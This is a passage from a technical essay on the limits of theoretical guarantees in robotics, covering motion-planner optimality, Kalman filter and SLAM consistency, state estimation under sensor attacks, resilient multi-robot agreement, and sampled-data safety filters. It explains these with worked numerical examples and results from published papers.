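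A bound like this makes a failed search informative. If the planner finds nothing after 22,000 samples in the square, the engineer has good reason to believe that no path with 10 cm of clearance exists. Without such a bound, the engineer could not tell whether there was no such path or the planner needed more time.

Shaw and colleagues' result covers finding a path but not how short the path is. *Sampling-based Roadmap Planners are Probably Near-Optimal after Finite Computation* (Dobson, Moustakides and Bekris, 2014) bounds the probability that the length of PRM*'s path is within a chosen percentage of that of the best path with a given clearance. *Densification Strategies for Anytime Motion Planning over Large Dense Roadmaps* (2016) describes a similar bound by Janson et al. for samples placed by a fixed rule. This bound is deterministic and depends on the size of the largest gap between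 samples. Both bounds are for roadmaps, so neither applies directly to RRT*.

### Robots with momentum

A robot with momentum can't follow an arbitrary straight line through its configuration space. Planners for such robots extend the tree by simulating a motor command for a short time. One version uses a fixed time step and keeps the command that brings the robot nearest to the sample. Tobias Kunz and Mike Stilman proved in 2014 that this version is not probabilistically complete, meaning that on some solvable problems its chance of success does not approach one however long it runs.

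A robot on a 10 m track shows how this can happen. It must advance between 2 and 3 m in each time step. It starts at 0 and must end a step between 2.6 and 2.9 m, which it can do in one step at the right speed. The planner samples the track uniformly, so its first sample has a 3% chance of landing in the goal interval. If that sample misses, the planner adds a node elsewhere between 2 and 3 m. After that, the start is the nearest node only for samples below 1.5 m, and the best command for those samples is the slowest, which ends at 2 m. Every other node is already at 2 m or beyond, so a step from there ends at 4 m or more. The planner therefore fails with probability 97%, even with unlimited samples.

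Choosing the command at random restores the guarantee in this example, although it looks less efficient than the rule that failed. At least a tenth of the samples are then nearest to the start, and 30% of the commands from there reach the goal, so the planner eventually succeeds with probability one.

### Convergence to an impossible cost

Jerome and Nascimento (2026), in _Does RRT* Work on Uneven Terrain Meshes?_, tested RRT* on simulated hills made of flat triangles. The original algorithm can't run on such a surface. The surface has no volume, so random points in three-dimensional space miss it. No ball fits inside it, so no path has clearance. A straight line between two slopes also usually leaves the ground.

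They therefore adapted the algorithm to sample points on the surface, keeping the original exponent. The simplest version connects nodes with straight chords and measures each connection by the length of its chord. They ran this version three times for each of five pairs of points, with 30,000 iterations per run, on terrain with slopes of up to 75°, and compared the results with exact shortest distances along the surface.

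The planner found a route every time, and the route length it reported converged. On the roughest terrain, though, that length was on average 2.7% below that of the shortest possible route. Measured along the ground, the routes through its nodes were about 0.5% longer than the shortest. A chord that cuts through a ridge is shorter than the ground it replaces. Where two half-metre stretches meet at a 60° turn, for example, the chord is 87 cm long instead of 1 m. Rewiring keeps whichever connection is shorter, so it keeps these chords. As with the biased sensor on the robot at the wall, the planner's log would show steady convergence despite this error.

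Extra samples didn't remove the error. Halving the step length roughly halves the error, but takes about four times as many samples to cover the surface. Rejecting chords that stray far from the ground also helped, but the strictest setting tested on the planner threw out about 60% of candidate connections, and finding the first route then took around 4,000 iterations instead of about 100.

The remedy was to replace each chord with a path along the surface and use that path's true length. The routes then came within 0.07% to 0.16% of the shortest on average, though each iteration took 1.2 to 1.5 times as long to compute. Jerome and Nascimento have no proof of optimality for either version, and they tested only small, artificial terrains without holes or overhangs. An error of 2.7% would seldom matter to a delivery robot, but a computed length that no real route can achieve proves that the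 planner was minimizing the wrong quantity.

### A guarantee added to a practical planner

Many engineers use RRT-Connect, which grows one tree from the start and another from the goal and tries to join them. It stops at the first path it finds and has no optimality guarantee. *AORRTC* (Wilson, Thomason and colleagues, 2025) builds an asymptotically optimal planner around it. The planner runs RRT-Connect, smooths the path and records its cost, then searches again for a path whose cost must be lower. It enforces this limit by treating cost as an extra dimension of the search space.

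Its optimality proof relies on an earlier theorem about this kind of repeated search. The theorem requires the robot's dynamics and the cost to be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that any change in the input changes the result by at most a fixed multiple of that change. It also requires the inner planner to be probabilistically complete. Wilson and colleagues argue briefly that their changes to RRT-Connect preserve this property.

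They tested the planners on about 700 simulated problems for a seven-joint Panda arm, with a limit of 10 seconds per attempt. The table gives results from two software libraries, OMPL and the faster VAMP, in two of the seven environments, a small bookshelf and a cage.

| Planner and library | Bookshelf solved | Cage solved | Median time to first path, cage | Median length of first path, cage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
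| RRT-Connect, OMPL | 100% | 100% | 25 ms | 20.8 |
| RRT*, OMPL | 38% | 0% | none | none |
| AORRTC, OMPL | 100% | 100% | 28 ms | 8.3 |
| RRT-Connect, VAMP | 100% | 100% | 0.6 ms | 15.4 |
| RRT*, VAMP | 99% | 40% | over half failed | over half failed |
| AORRTC, VAMP | 100% | 100% | 1.0 ms | 7.1 |

AORRTC's first path is a smoothed RRT-Connect path, but Wilson and colleagues did not smooth the paths they reported for RRT-Connect. AORRTC's shorter first paths are therefore not evidence for its optimality theorem, which concerns how the path improves afterward. In that later phase, AORRTC converged sooner, and to better paths, than the other optimal planners tested. The true optimum for these problems was unknown, so the team used the best path from more than 700 runs as an estimate.

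The same theorem applies to RRT* in both libraries, but on the bookshelf, RRT* succeeded within 10 seconds in 38% of runs in one library and 99% in the other.

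## Sensor errors and attacks that break estimation guarantees

The planners and controllers discussed so far all start from a known position or a known error. On a real robot, a program called an estimator has to estimate these from imperfect sensor readings, and estimators have their own theorems. The standard estimator, the Kalman filter, outputs an estimate and a variance, which indicates how much the rest of the software should trust the estimate. When the filter's assumptions fail, the estimate can be badly wrong while the variance keeps shrinking.

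### The Kalman filter and its optimality theorem

For the robot at the wall, the filter stores an estimate x of the distance and a variance P, the mean squared error it expects x to have. It repeats two steps:

1. Predict: when the robot moves, add the commanded change in distance to x, and add the variance Q of the motion error to P.
2. Update: when a reading z arrives from a sensor with noise variance R, compute the gain K = P/(P + R). Move the estimate to x + K(z − x) and cut the variance to (1 − K)P.

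If the estimate is much less certain than the sensor, K is close to 1 and the new estimate is close to the reading. If the estimate is already good, K is small and the reading barely changes it. With several unknowns, x becomes a vector and P a covariance matrix, but the steps stay the same.

No estimator has a smaller mean squared error than the Kalman filter if the motion and the readings depend linearly on the state, Q, R and the starting variance are correct, and the noise meets three conditions. The noise must be Gaussian, independent of the starting error, and white, meaning that its value at one step carries no information about its value at another. If the noise isn't Gaussian, the Kalman filter is still the best estimator that is linear in the readings, but a nonlinear one may be better. For example, the median of many readings can be far more accurate than their average if a few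 of them are far off.

In the ideal case, the reported variance is also correct. *Exploiting Symmetries to Design EKFs with Consistency Properties for Navigation and SLAM* (2019) notes that the inverse of this variance then equals the Fisher information, a standard measure of how much the data reveal about the state.

Suppose the robot is parked 100 cm from the wall. Its estimate is 100 cm with a variance of 4 cm² (a standard deviation of 2 cm), and the rangefinder's noise has the same variance. One pulse goes through an open door and gives a reading of 200 cm. The gain is 0.5, so the estimate jumps to 150 cm and the variance falls to 2 cm². The filter now reports a standard deviation of 1.4 cm, but its estimate is off by 50 cm. A perfect reading would have reduced the variance by the same amount, because the measurement z doesn't appear in the formula for the variance P.

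Accurate readings correct the estimate slowly. After n of them, the error is 100/(n + 2) cm, but the reported standard deviation has also fallen, to 2/√(n + 2) cm. The error comes within two reported standard deviations only after 623 accurate readings.

Most practical filters have a gate that rejects any reading too far from the prediction. A gate set at three standard deviations would have rejected this reading, which was 35 standard deviations away. But if the filter starts from the bad reading, the same gate rejects every correct reading afterwards.

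Correlated errors are harder to catch because each reading looks reasonable. Suppose 3 cm² of the rangefinder's variance comes from noise that is independent at each reading, and the other 1 cm² comes from an offset that stays the same for the whole run. The filter treats all 4 cm² as independent noise. After 100 readings, starting from a very uncertain estimate, it reports a standard deviation of 0.2 cm. The actual standard deviation is √(3/100 + 1), about 1 cm, and further readings will barely reduce it.

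Both examples are failures of estimator consistency, the agreement between an estimator's reported and actual errors. *Analysis and Improvement of the Consistency of Extended Kalman Filter based SLAM* (Huang, Mourikis and Roumeliotis) uses a slightly one-sided definition, in which the errors must average zero and their covariance must be no larger than the one the filter calculates. A filter that overestimates its error covariance can therefore pass. This is reasonable because a planner that leaves too much room around a pillar does less harm than one that leaves too little.

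### A convergence theorem for maps

In simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), a robot without a map measures landmarks around it and estimates their positions along with its own. The classic method estimates them all with one Kalman filter.

In 2001 Dissanayake and colleagues proved that the linear version of this method converges. As observations arrive, the map's uncertainty, measured by the determinant of any submatrix of its covariance, never grows. In the limit the landmark errors become fully correlated, so the landmarks' relative positions are known exactly. Their absolute positions stay uncertain, with a lower bound that depends on the robot's initial position uncertainty. According to Andrade Cetto, Vidal Calleja and Sanfeliu in *Stochastic State Estimation for Simultaneous Localization and Map Building in Mobile Robotics*, the proof of this bound covers only one landmark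 and a robot with no motion noise.

A robot on a straight track shows why the theorem is plausible. Its starting position has a standard deviation of 10 cm, and each measurement of its distance to a post has a standard deviation of 2 cm. After 100 readings, the filter estimates that distance to within 0.2 cm. The post's position on the track is still uncertain by about 10 cm, and the robot's own position is as uncertain as before. These uncertainties are correct because the readings depend only on the distance between the robot and the post.

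A robot that can turn has a heading, and a landmark's calculated position depends on the sine and cosine of that heading. The usual tool for such nonlinear problems is the extended Kalman filter (EKF), which the 2001 theorem doesn't cover. Barrau and Bonnabel (2015) describe its steps in *An EKF-SLAM algorithm with consistency properties*. The filter moves the estimate forward with the full nonlinear equations, replaces those equations with linear approximations at the latest estimate, and then applies the ordinary Kalman update as if the approximations were exact.

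### The stationary robot

*A Counter Example to the Theory of Simultaneous Localization and Map Building*, published the same year by Julier and Uhlmann, examines a very simple nonlinear case in which a stationary robot repeatedly measures the range and bearing of a single beacon. The robot has no other information about its heading, so its heading variance should stay at its initial value.

The filter can provably become more certain of the robot's heading without any new information about it. The gain on the heading is zero only if the estimated direction of the beacon is the same as when the filter first added the beacon to the map, and noise changes that estimate at almost every reading. In a simulation with the beacon about 120 m away, the standard deviation of the heading fell from 5° to at most 1.2°, which left the variance below 6% of its starting value.

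They also showed that engineers can't fix this by tuning the filter, because if it alters the heading for one value of the sensor noise, it does so for every finite value.

Another of Julier and Uhlmann's examples is weaker evidence. The robot jumps instantly to a new place, and the filter is given the exact displacement in global coordinates. The heading variance then drops sharply. Some of this drop is genuine, although Julier and Uhlmann call it spurious too. The beacon's apparent shift gives the direction of the jump relative to the robot, and comparing that with the known global direction reveals the heading.

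Their last simulation is the most worrying for anyone who relies on trials. A robot drove in a circle among five beacons with realistic motion noise. For the first 3,000 steps, the errors stayed within two reported standard deviations and the filter seemed to work, but the map became inconsistent before step 5,000. Most published experiments at the time covered only a few hundred steps, and the few long ones used a compass, which suppresses the heading error.

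Five years later, Durrant-Whyte and Bailey's tutorial *Simultaneous Localization and Mapping* (2006) nevertheless described SLAM as solved at the theoretical level. Bailey must have known about the problem, since he also led one of the simulation studies that documented it. A fair reading is that the field had a sound formulation and a theorem for the linear case, but many readers thought the theorem covered more than it did.

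### How linearisation produces false information

Huang and Dissanayake (2007), in *Convergence and Consistency Analysis for Extended Kalman Filter based SLAM*, asked why the filter's errors always made it too confident, when an approximation ought to err in both directions. They answered with a pair of equations. Suppose two measurements of the difference between x and y give

x − y ≈ 99.8 and x − y ≈ 100.1.

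These tell us that the difference is about 100 and nothing about x or y separately. Now let the linearisation get the coefficient of x slightly wrong, differently each time:

1.01x − y ≈ 99.8 and 0.99x − y ≈ 100.1.

The pair now has a unique but meaningless solution, x = −15 and y = −114.95. An error in the coefficients can make an unsolvable pair solvable, but the reverse almost never happens by chance, so the mistakes add information rather than remove it.

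In SLAM, the faulty coefficient is the estimated distance to the landmark. A small heading error shifts the landmark sideways by the error times the distance, so the filter's equation for the landmark's sideways position includes the heading multiplied by the estimated distance. If the estimate is 100 m at one reading and 101 m at the next, subtracting the two equations leaves an apparent measurement of the heading. Each of these measurements is very weak, but they accumulate over hundreds of readings.

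Huang and Dissanayake proved that most of the 2001 convergence results hold in the nonlinear problem if the filter computes its slopes at the true positions. The lower bound, however, grows with distance, because a heading uncertainty of 10° adds 1.7 m of sideways uncertainty to a landmark 10 m away, no matter how good the sensor is. But the robot doesn't know the true positions, and if the filter computes its slopes at the latest estimates instead, the reported heading variance can fall to zero.

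The damage depends on how uncertain the robot's starting heading is. In simulations with noise typical of an indoor laser scanner, 1,000 updates pushed the landmark's reported uncertainty far below the correct limit when the starting heading had a standard deviation of 10°. At 1.8°, the effect was too small to see on the plot. This dependence explains why a compass helped and why so many robots have worked well enough with a filter that lacks a valid guarantee. Huang and Dissanayake's proofs assume point landmarks, small zero-mean Gaussian noise, and software that always matches each reading to the right landmark.

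Huang and colleagues (a different Huang) gave the general explanation in 2008. Shifting or rotating the robot and all the landmarks together would change no sensor reading. A flat map therefore has three unobservable directions, two shifts and a rotation, and an estimator should gain no information along them. They proved that the standard EKF's equations have only two unobservable directions. The rotation is missing, so the filter gains what they call "nonexistent" information about the heading, and it then underestimates its uncertainty in the other variables too. The argument doesn't involve the sensor noise, so inflating the noise can't restore the missing direction. Iterating each update to get a better linearisation doesn't restore it either.

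### Repairs and the errors they leave

Huang and colleagues proposed computing each slope from the filter's first estimate of each position, even when it has better ones. The coefficients then agree from one reading to the next, and all three directions stay unobservable. But the first estimate is usually the worst, and if it is far off, the slopes approximate the real equations poorly. Their later observability-constrained filter picks the linearisation points with the smallest expected error among those that keep the three directions unobservable.

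Barrau and Bonnabel avoided the compromise by redefining the filter's error. The standard filter subtracts the estimate from the truth, component by component. Their invariant filter defines the position errors jointly with the heading error, so that a rotation of the whole world gives the same error vector wherever the robot and the landmarks are. The filter can then use its latest estimates to compute the slopes without creating false information. For flat maps with point landmarks, they proved that the filter's information about the position and orientation of the global frame never increases.

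This theorem removes one cause of overconfidence, but it does not prove that the reported variance is correct, because the filter still linearises and still depends on the noise variances and on matching landmarks correctly. Huang and colleagues state that nobody can construct a provably consistent estimator for SLAM, so engineers have to check consistency by experiment.

The same problem persists in robots that navigate with a camera and inertial sensors, which cannot observe their global position in three dimensions or their rotation about the vertical. *Observability and Consistency Analysis for Visual-Inertial Navigation with Anchored Feature Parameterizations* (Cohen, Korotkine and Forbes, 2026) reports that standard filters for these systems are still overconfident. It studies a common design called anchoring, in which the software stores each landmark relative to the camera position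 from which it was first seen. Anchoring stops changes in the landmark estimates from creating false information, but changes in the estimate of the robot's own motion still create it, so the filter also needs one of the other repairs. On five recorded sequences, anchoring alone performed about as well as the repaired filters that store landmarks in global coordinates, so it might be a reasonable choice when computing power is limited.

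The invariant approach also loses some of its exactness on real hardware. *Nonlinear Observer Design for Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2026) points out that the invariant filter's linearisation of the inertial errors is exact when the sensor biases are known. On a robot, the biases drift and the filter has to estimate them. The original problem also remains in newer designs. According to *Equivariant Filter Transformations for Consistent and Efficient Visual--Inertial Navigation* (2026), equivariant filters, which are built on the symmetries of the estimation problem, can be inconsistent for the same reason.

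To fix this, that paper changes coordinates so that the unobservable directions no longer depend on the estimate. *T-ESKF* (2025) applies the same idea to the ordinary camera-inertial filter. *Affine EKF* (2024) proves necessary and sufficient conditions for a linearisation to preserve the correct unobservable directions, so a designer can check this property on paper before building anything. *Iterated Invariant EKF for 3D Landmark-Aided Inertial Navigation* (2026) combines iteration, which fails on its own, with an invariant filter for small aircraft.

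### A certified optimum far from the truth

Other estimators replace the filter with a single optimization over the whole problem. Their loss function limits the influence of outliers but usually has many local minima. Certifiable methods solve a relaxed version of the problem in which every local minimum is global. If the relaxed solution also satisfies the original problem's constraints, the method returns it with a certificate, a checkable proof that no other estimate has a lower loss.

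The certificate doesn't guarantee that the lowest-cost estimate is near the truth. The robot 100 cm from the wall might take ten readings, of which four hit the wall and read 100 cm, and six go through the open door and read 200 cm. If the cost of a reading is its squared error in units of the sensor's 2 cm standard deviation, capped at 9, an estimate of 100 cm has a total cost of 54, because the six 200 cm readings each reach the cap. An estimate of 200 cm has a total cost of 36. A certifiable solver would therefore return 200 cm with a valid certificate.

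Luca Carlone's *Estimation Contracts for Outlier-Robust Geometric Perception* (2022) addresses this gap with estimation contracts, which are conditions on the readings under which a given algorithm's output is guaranteed to be close to the truth. For example, suppose the rangefinder's algorithm chooses the distance that has the most readings within 6 cm of it, and more than half of all the readings lie within 6 cm of the true distance. The chosen distance has at least as many readings within 6 cm as the true one does, so it also has more than half. Two groups that each contain more than half of the readings must share at least one. That reading is within 6 cm of both the true distance and the estimate, so the estimate is wrong by at most 12 cm.

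A single shared reading isn't enough to determine a full position and orientation. Even several shared landmarks can be insufficient: if they all lie on one line, the rotation about that line remains undetermined. A contract must therefore limit the number of outliers and restrict how the good data are arranged.

If most measurements are outliers, no method can guarantee a single good estimate. For this case, Carlone's monograph examines list-decodable regression, which returns a short list of estimates and guarantees that at least one is close to the true value. For the ten readings, the list would be 100 cm and 200 cm, and the robot would need other information to choose between them.

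A contract is hard to use because the readings alone don't show whether its conditions hold. The same ten readings could come from a wall at 100 cm beside an open door or from a wall at 200 cm with people walking past. To check the conditions, someone has to know the building or add a sensor that fails in a different way.

### Sensors under an attacker's control

Bad readings from an open door are accidental, and those from a glass wall might partly cancel when averaged. Security researchers instead assume the worst case, in which an attacker chooses the false readings to do the most harm.

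The central theorem concerns a linear system in which an attacker controls at most k sensors and can make them report anything. The designer doesn't know which sensors the attacker controls. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) states that, without noise, software can recover the exact state if and only if the system stays observable after any 2k sensors are removed, meaning that the remaining sensors' readings over time determine the state.

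To see why the number is 2k, suppose that some set of p − 2k sensors gives the same readings in state 1 and state 2. Divide the other 2k sensors into two groups of k, A and B. If the system is in state 1, an attacker who controls A can make those sensors report what they would in state 2. If the system is in state 2, an attacker who controls B can make those sensors report what they would in state 1. In both cases, the readings from A match state 2, the readings from B match state 1 and the rest match both, so no algorithm can tell the cases apart, however much computing power it has.

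The number of attacked sensors, k, must therefore be less than half the total, p. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) states that correct reconstruction is impossible once half or more of the sensors are under attack.

Most of the sensors must be correct, but that isn't always enough. Three rangefinders aimed at the same wall can tolerate one corrupted sensor, because any one of them can determine the distance. Two satellite receivers and a wheel-speed sensor can't always do so, because removing both receivers leaves only the speed, which doesn't determine the position. If the receivers disagree by a constant 50 m, the software can detect an error but can't identify which receiver is wrong.

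The count also assumes that the attacker has to corrupt each sensor separately. Receivers that pick up the same false signal fail together, so adding more of the same kind may never bring the corrupted share below half.

Real sensors are noisy, which makes exact recovery impossible because a small enough false signal looks like noise. *Fast state estimation under sensor attacks* (2020) assumes bounded noise and a known upper limit on the number of corrupted sensors. Like most work in this area, it also assumes that the set of corrupted sensors stays fixed, which is false if an attacker moves from one sensor to another. The simplest algorithm tries every possible set of uncorrupted sensors, which is quick for three rangefinders but means trying 167,960 combinations for 20 sensors with 9 corrupted.

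*Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) extends the theorem to attackers who also corrupt motor commands. The extended theorem requires a stronger form of observability, again with twice the number of corrupted channels. For linear systems, recovering the state and identifying the attack are equivalent problems, so a robot that can do one can also do the other.

### Agreement among robots when some lie

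A team of robots often has to agree on a number, such as a common heading. If each robot repeatedly adjusts its value towards the average of its neighbours' values, the team converges, but one robot that never changes its own value can make all the others converge to that value.

The standard defence is an algorithm called Weighted-Mean Subsequence Reduced (W-MSR). Each robot sorts the values it receives, discards up to F of the highest values above its own and up to F of the lowest below it, and averages the rest with its own. If no more than F neighbours send false values, every remaining value lies within the range of the robot's own value and those of its honest neighbours, so false values can't pull the average outside that range.

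Staying in that range is a safety property. Reaching agreement also requires a condition on the network, even when every robot reports its heading truthfully. For example, two teams of three robots start at headings of 0° and 10°, respectively. Each robot is linked to both of its teammates and to one member of the other team. With F = 1, each robot in the first team receives 0°, 0° and 10°, and discards the 10°. Each robot in the second team likewise discards the 0° it receives. This filtering, meant as a defence, keeps the two teams 10° apart for ever.

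A condition called robustness rules this out. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of robots, at least one group contains a robot with r or more neighbours outside its own group. A refinement, (r, s)-robustness, also counts how many robots have that many outside neighbours. *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (2025) quotes the main result, that W-MSR produces agreement despite F malicious robots in total if the network is (F + 1, F + 1)-robust at all times. The example fails because each robot has only one neighbour outside its team, and F = 1 requires two.

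*Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) gives a network's maximum robustness as half the number of robots, rounded up, which is 25 for a team of 49 or 50. The paper constructs networks that reach this maximum with the fewest possible links. In its simulations, the honest robots still agreed with 24 malicious robots present, or with 12 in the network designed to tolerate up to 12 malicious neighbours per robot.

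Moving robots can't easily guarantee such a network at all times. *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) lists practical objections to W-MSR. The algorithm needs dense communication, and checking a network's robustness is NP-hard, so it becomes impractical for large teams. The robots must also share a value for F, and a poor guess can degrade the result or prevent agreement. The 2025 paper on resilience-aware control avoids the NP-hard check by using a different sufficient condition, based on how many neighbours each honest robot has, which is easy to count while the robots are driving.

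The choice of F is the weakest of these assumptions, because one machine can pretend to be several. *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (2026) tested this case on real robots. Five legitimate robots tried to agree on a heading while three malicious robots each added two false identities, for nine malicious identities in all. W-MSR could have withstood the three malicious robots alone, because eight robots that can all communicate with each other form a (4, 4)-robust network. The false identities raised the apparent number of robots to fourteen. A network of that size can be at most (7, 7)-robust, which is enough to guarantee resilience against six malicious identities but not nine.

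Without a defence, the whole team quickly adopted the malicious heading and crashed. An earlier method weights messages by trust values that each robot calculates during operation. Robots using it accepted malicious messages at the start and also ended near the malicious heading. With the new method, the robots excluded all the malicious messages and agreed on a heading within the range of their own starting headings.

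This defence doesn't need an honest majority, but it does need trust values that separate legitimate senders from malicious ones. A test with five legitimate robots and one kind of attack can't establish how often the values will do that.

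## Safety filters proved in continuous time and run in discrete time

Robots often take commands from learned controllers or untrained operators, with no proof that the commands are safe. Engineers can put a safety filter between the source and the motors. The filter changes each command only as much as needed to keep the robot in a safe set of states. It gets the robot's state from an estimator, so any estimation error affects it directly. Its proof also assumes that it recalculates the command continuously, but a computer can only do so at intervals.

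### Control barrier functions

Many filters use a control barrier function, a function h of the robot's state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. For a robot near a wall, h can be the distance to the wall. Given a desired command u_d, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

choose u to minimise (u − u_d)², subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh.

The constant γ limits how quickly the robot may approach the edge. If u_d already satisfies the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged. In most robot models, dh/dt is a constant plus a multiple of u, so the filter only has to solve a quadratic program, which computers can do very quickly.

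The condition prevents h from shrinking faster than the rate γh. A quantity that shrinks at exactly that rate decays like e^(−γt) and never reaches zero, so h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt), and a robot that starts in the safe set stays there.

The filter calculates dh/dt from a model, so the proof assumes that the model is exact and that the filter knows the true state. It also assumes that the motors can always deliver some command that satisfies the condition (enough actuator authority) and that arithmetic is exact, although computers round. Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations...*, point out that the filter must also solve its problem infinitely fast, because the condition must hold at every instant. They add that many robots have nevertheless run such filters successfully, especially with short sampling periods.

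### Driving at a wall

Suppose the robot sets its speed v towards the wall directly. Then dh/dt = −v, and the condition becomes v ≤ γh. If the operator keeps asking for more speed than this, the filter allows exactly γh. A digital filter computes that speed once per sampling period T and holds it until the next computation, so a robot that starts at distance h ends the period at

h − γhT = h(1 − γT).

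With γ = 10 per second, T = 0.15 s and h = 0.4 m, the filter allows a speed of 4 m/s. The robot travels 0.6 m before the filter runs again and ends 0.2 m past the wall, although the command satisfied the condition when the filter computed it.

The robot never crosses the wall if T is at most 1/γ, here 0.1 s, because 1 − γT is then not negative. The formula is the same as for the robot that had to stop at a set distance, with a = γT, but here any overshoot is a collision. If each reading also arrives one period late, the gain a must be at most 1/4 to avoid overshoot, and the longest safe period falls to 0.025 s.

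### Commands with no immediate effect

Brunke and colleagues found a subtler failure that occurred even with a very short period. Consider a drone that moves only up and down, with height z and vertical velocity v. The command u is the thrust beyond what the drone needs to hover, and it changes v at the rate bu. A common choice of safe set is an ellipse centred on some height c:

h = 1 − p(z − c)² − qv².

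Differentiating gives

dh/dt = −2p(z − c)v − 2qbvu.

At v = 0, both terms vanish and the condition becomes 0 ≥ −γh. This is true throughout the safe set for any u, so the filter accepts every command, including full downward thrust at the lowest permitted height. In continuous time this would last only an instant, because the drone would start to fall and the filter would respond. A digital filter holds the command for a whole sampling period. It may then need a violent correction, which can bring v back through zero and start the cycle again. Control engineers call this rapid switching "chattering".

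Brunke and colleagues simulated a safety filter on a model fitted to quadrotor data, with γ = 1 and a period of 0.001 s, a thousand times shorter than the wall example would require. The original controller's output was a constant −0.1, but the filter's output swung between −3.20 and 2.04, and the system left the safe set.

The theorem still holds, because the standard definition of a control barrier function requires the command to affect dh/dt at every state, and the ellipse breaks this condition wherever v = 0. Designers often don't check the condition, and a different ellipse would break it too. *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig, 2024) shows that if commands always push the state in the same directions, any closed and bounded safe set described by one smooth function contains inactive states, where the command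 doesn't affect dh/dt. One such state is the point of the set furthest in a direction at right angles to every push. There the pushes run along the boundary, so they don't affect dh/dt. For the drone, a push changes velocity, so the direction at right angles is height, and the furthest points are the top and bottom of the ellipse, where v = 0.

### Three remedies on a small drone

Brunke and colleagues repeated the test on a Crazyflie, a quadrotor weighing 33 g. It hovered at 1.25 m, and then the controller commanded thrust 5% below the drone's weight to make it sink. The safe set reached down to about 25 cm, so the drone could leave it without hitting the floor. It left the set both without a filter and with the standard filter, whose corrections jumped between −14% and +37% of the drone's weight. The paper gives the sampling period as 0.167 s, possibly a misprint for 0.0167 s, since the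 follow-up flights ran at 60 computations per second.

The first remedy adds a penalty that pulls the command towards a backup controller, in this case hovering, as the command's effect on h approaches zero. The drone stayed in the safe set, and the remaining chatter was between −0.16% and +2% of its weight. The penalty takes almost no computing time, but someone has to design a backup known to be safe. If the backup doesn't move the robot away from the inactive states, the backup stays in control forever.

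The second remedy rotates the ellipse by 30° so that the inactive states lie where the original controller is harmless. With this change, the drone settled into a hover without chattering. To use this method, a designer must know where the inactive states are and check that the rotated function is still a valid barrier function.

The third remedy replaces the ellipse with a region bounded by straight lines, chosen so that the command always affects the distance to each line. This also stopped the chattering but excluded much of the original safe set. The drone briefly left the smaller region while staying inside the original one. Brunke and colleagues attribute this departure to an inaccurate model or the long sampling period. They report no repeat flights for any of the filters, so the experiments show that the failure happens on hardware but not how often each remedy works.

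The follow-up paper uses two overlapping ellipses and keeps the drone in the region they share. The function for one ellipse does not constrain the thrust when the drone climbs at 2.5 m/s, and the function for the other does not when it descends at 2.5 m/s. The shared region allows only about 0.66 m/s either way, so at least one function always constrains the thrust. A real quadrotor running this filter 60 times per second stayed in the safe set, whereas with a single ellipse it oscillated and left the set.

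### What a guarantee between samples costs

Brunke and colleagues also derive a sampling period short enough to guarantee safety between computations. The designer first shrinks the safe set by requiring h to stay above a margin d. The period must then satisfy

T ≤ (1/L)·ln(1 + γdL/(KMS)).

S is the fastest rate at which the state can change, and M limits how strongly the command affects h. L and K limit how sharply the robot's motion and the filtered command vary with the state. In the wall example the bound reduces to T ≤ d/S, so the margin must cover the distance the robot can travel at top speed in one period. At 4 m/s with a 0.15 s period, that distance is 60 cm. At 0.1 s the bound requires a 40 cm margin, although the exact calculation shows that none is needed.

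In simulation at 10,000 computations per second, the two ellipses needed margins of only 0.0002 and 0.0007, on functions with a maximum of 1. At 100 per second, the margins were so large that sometimes no command satisfied the conditions. The same filter without margins still behaved well at that rate, but with no guarantee. For the single ellipse, no margin worked even at 10,000 per second, because chattering made K too large.

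Other versions of the guarantee have the same difficulty. *Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (Usevitch, 2026) proves safety for teams of robots, with a margin proportional to the sampling period. In the wall example, this margin is also 60 cm. The paper's results are purely theoretical. *Control-Aware Separating Hyperplanes for Control Barrier Functions in Planar Navigation* (2026) gives an explicit limit on the sampling period for a robot that commands its acceleration. With both of its rate constants at 10 per second, the limit is about 62 milliseconds. The proof assumes that obstacles keep a constant velocity during each period, which a pedestrian might not do.

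A less cautious approach predicts how h will change over the coming period. Liu, Xiao and Belta (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control*, require h at the next computation to be at least h·e^(−γT), the value that the continuous proof would guarantee. They add a correction for the curvature of h in between. The wall example has no curvature, so the condition becomes

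v ≤ h(1 − e^(−γT))/T.

At 0.4 m with T = 0.15 s, this allows 2.07 m/s instead of 4 m/s. The lower speed is enough to make the long period safe, and the robot ends the period 9 cm from the wall.

Liu and colleagues simulated a wheeled robot that had to get past a round obstacle and reach a target within five seconds, with a control period of 0.1 s. When the robot started out pointing at the obstacle or 15° to one side, the standard filter let it cross the obstacle's edge. The corrected filter kept it out, but the robot reached states where no command satisfied both the safety condition and the deadline. A third version let h fall further in each period, though never below zero, and the robot reached the target from every starting direction tested. Both the corrected filter and the third version depend on a bound for the second derivative of h, which the program estimates from a few points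 in each period.

### A crane on a moving deck

A filter that covers both sampling and disturbances has worked on a physical crane. In *Safe Payload Transfer with Ship-Mounted Cranes*, Daş, Welch and colleagues (2025) mounted the crane on a platform that swayed 5 cm to either side once a second, like a ship at sea. The crane had to lower a pipe 4 cm wide into a 5 cm opening at the bottom of a funnel. Their predictive controller compares h now with its predicted value at the next computation and subtracts a margin for what might go wrong in between. With this margin, the pipe stayed within the safety limit both in simulation and on the crane, whereas it violated the limit in both with the ordinary constraint h ≥ 0.

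The theorem requires the margin to cover the worst possible disturbance and command. The controller can't calculate that margin, because the disturbance is unknown and it hasn't chosen the command yet. Instead, it calculates margins for a sample of states around the estimate, assuming that the last command continues, and uses the largest. A disturbance that the sample misses could require a larger margin, so the trial is better evidence for this crane than the theorem.

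### Delay, measurement error and wrong models

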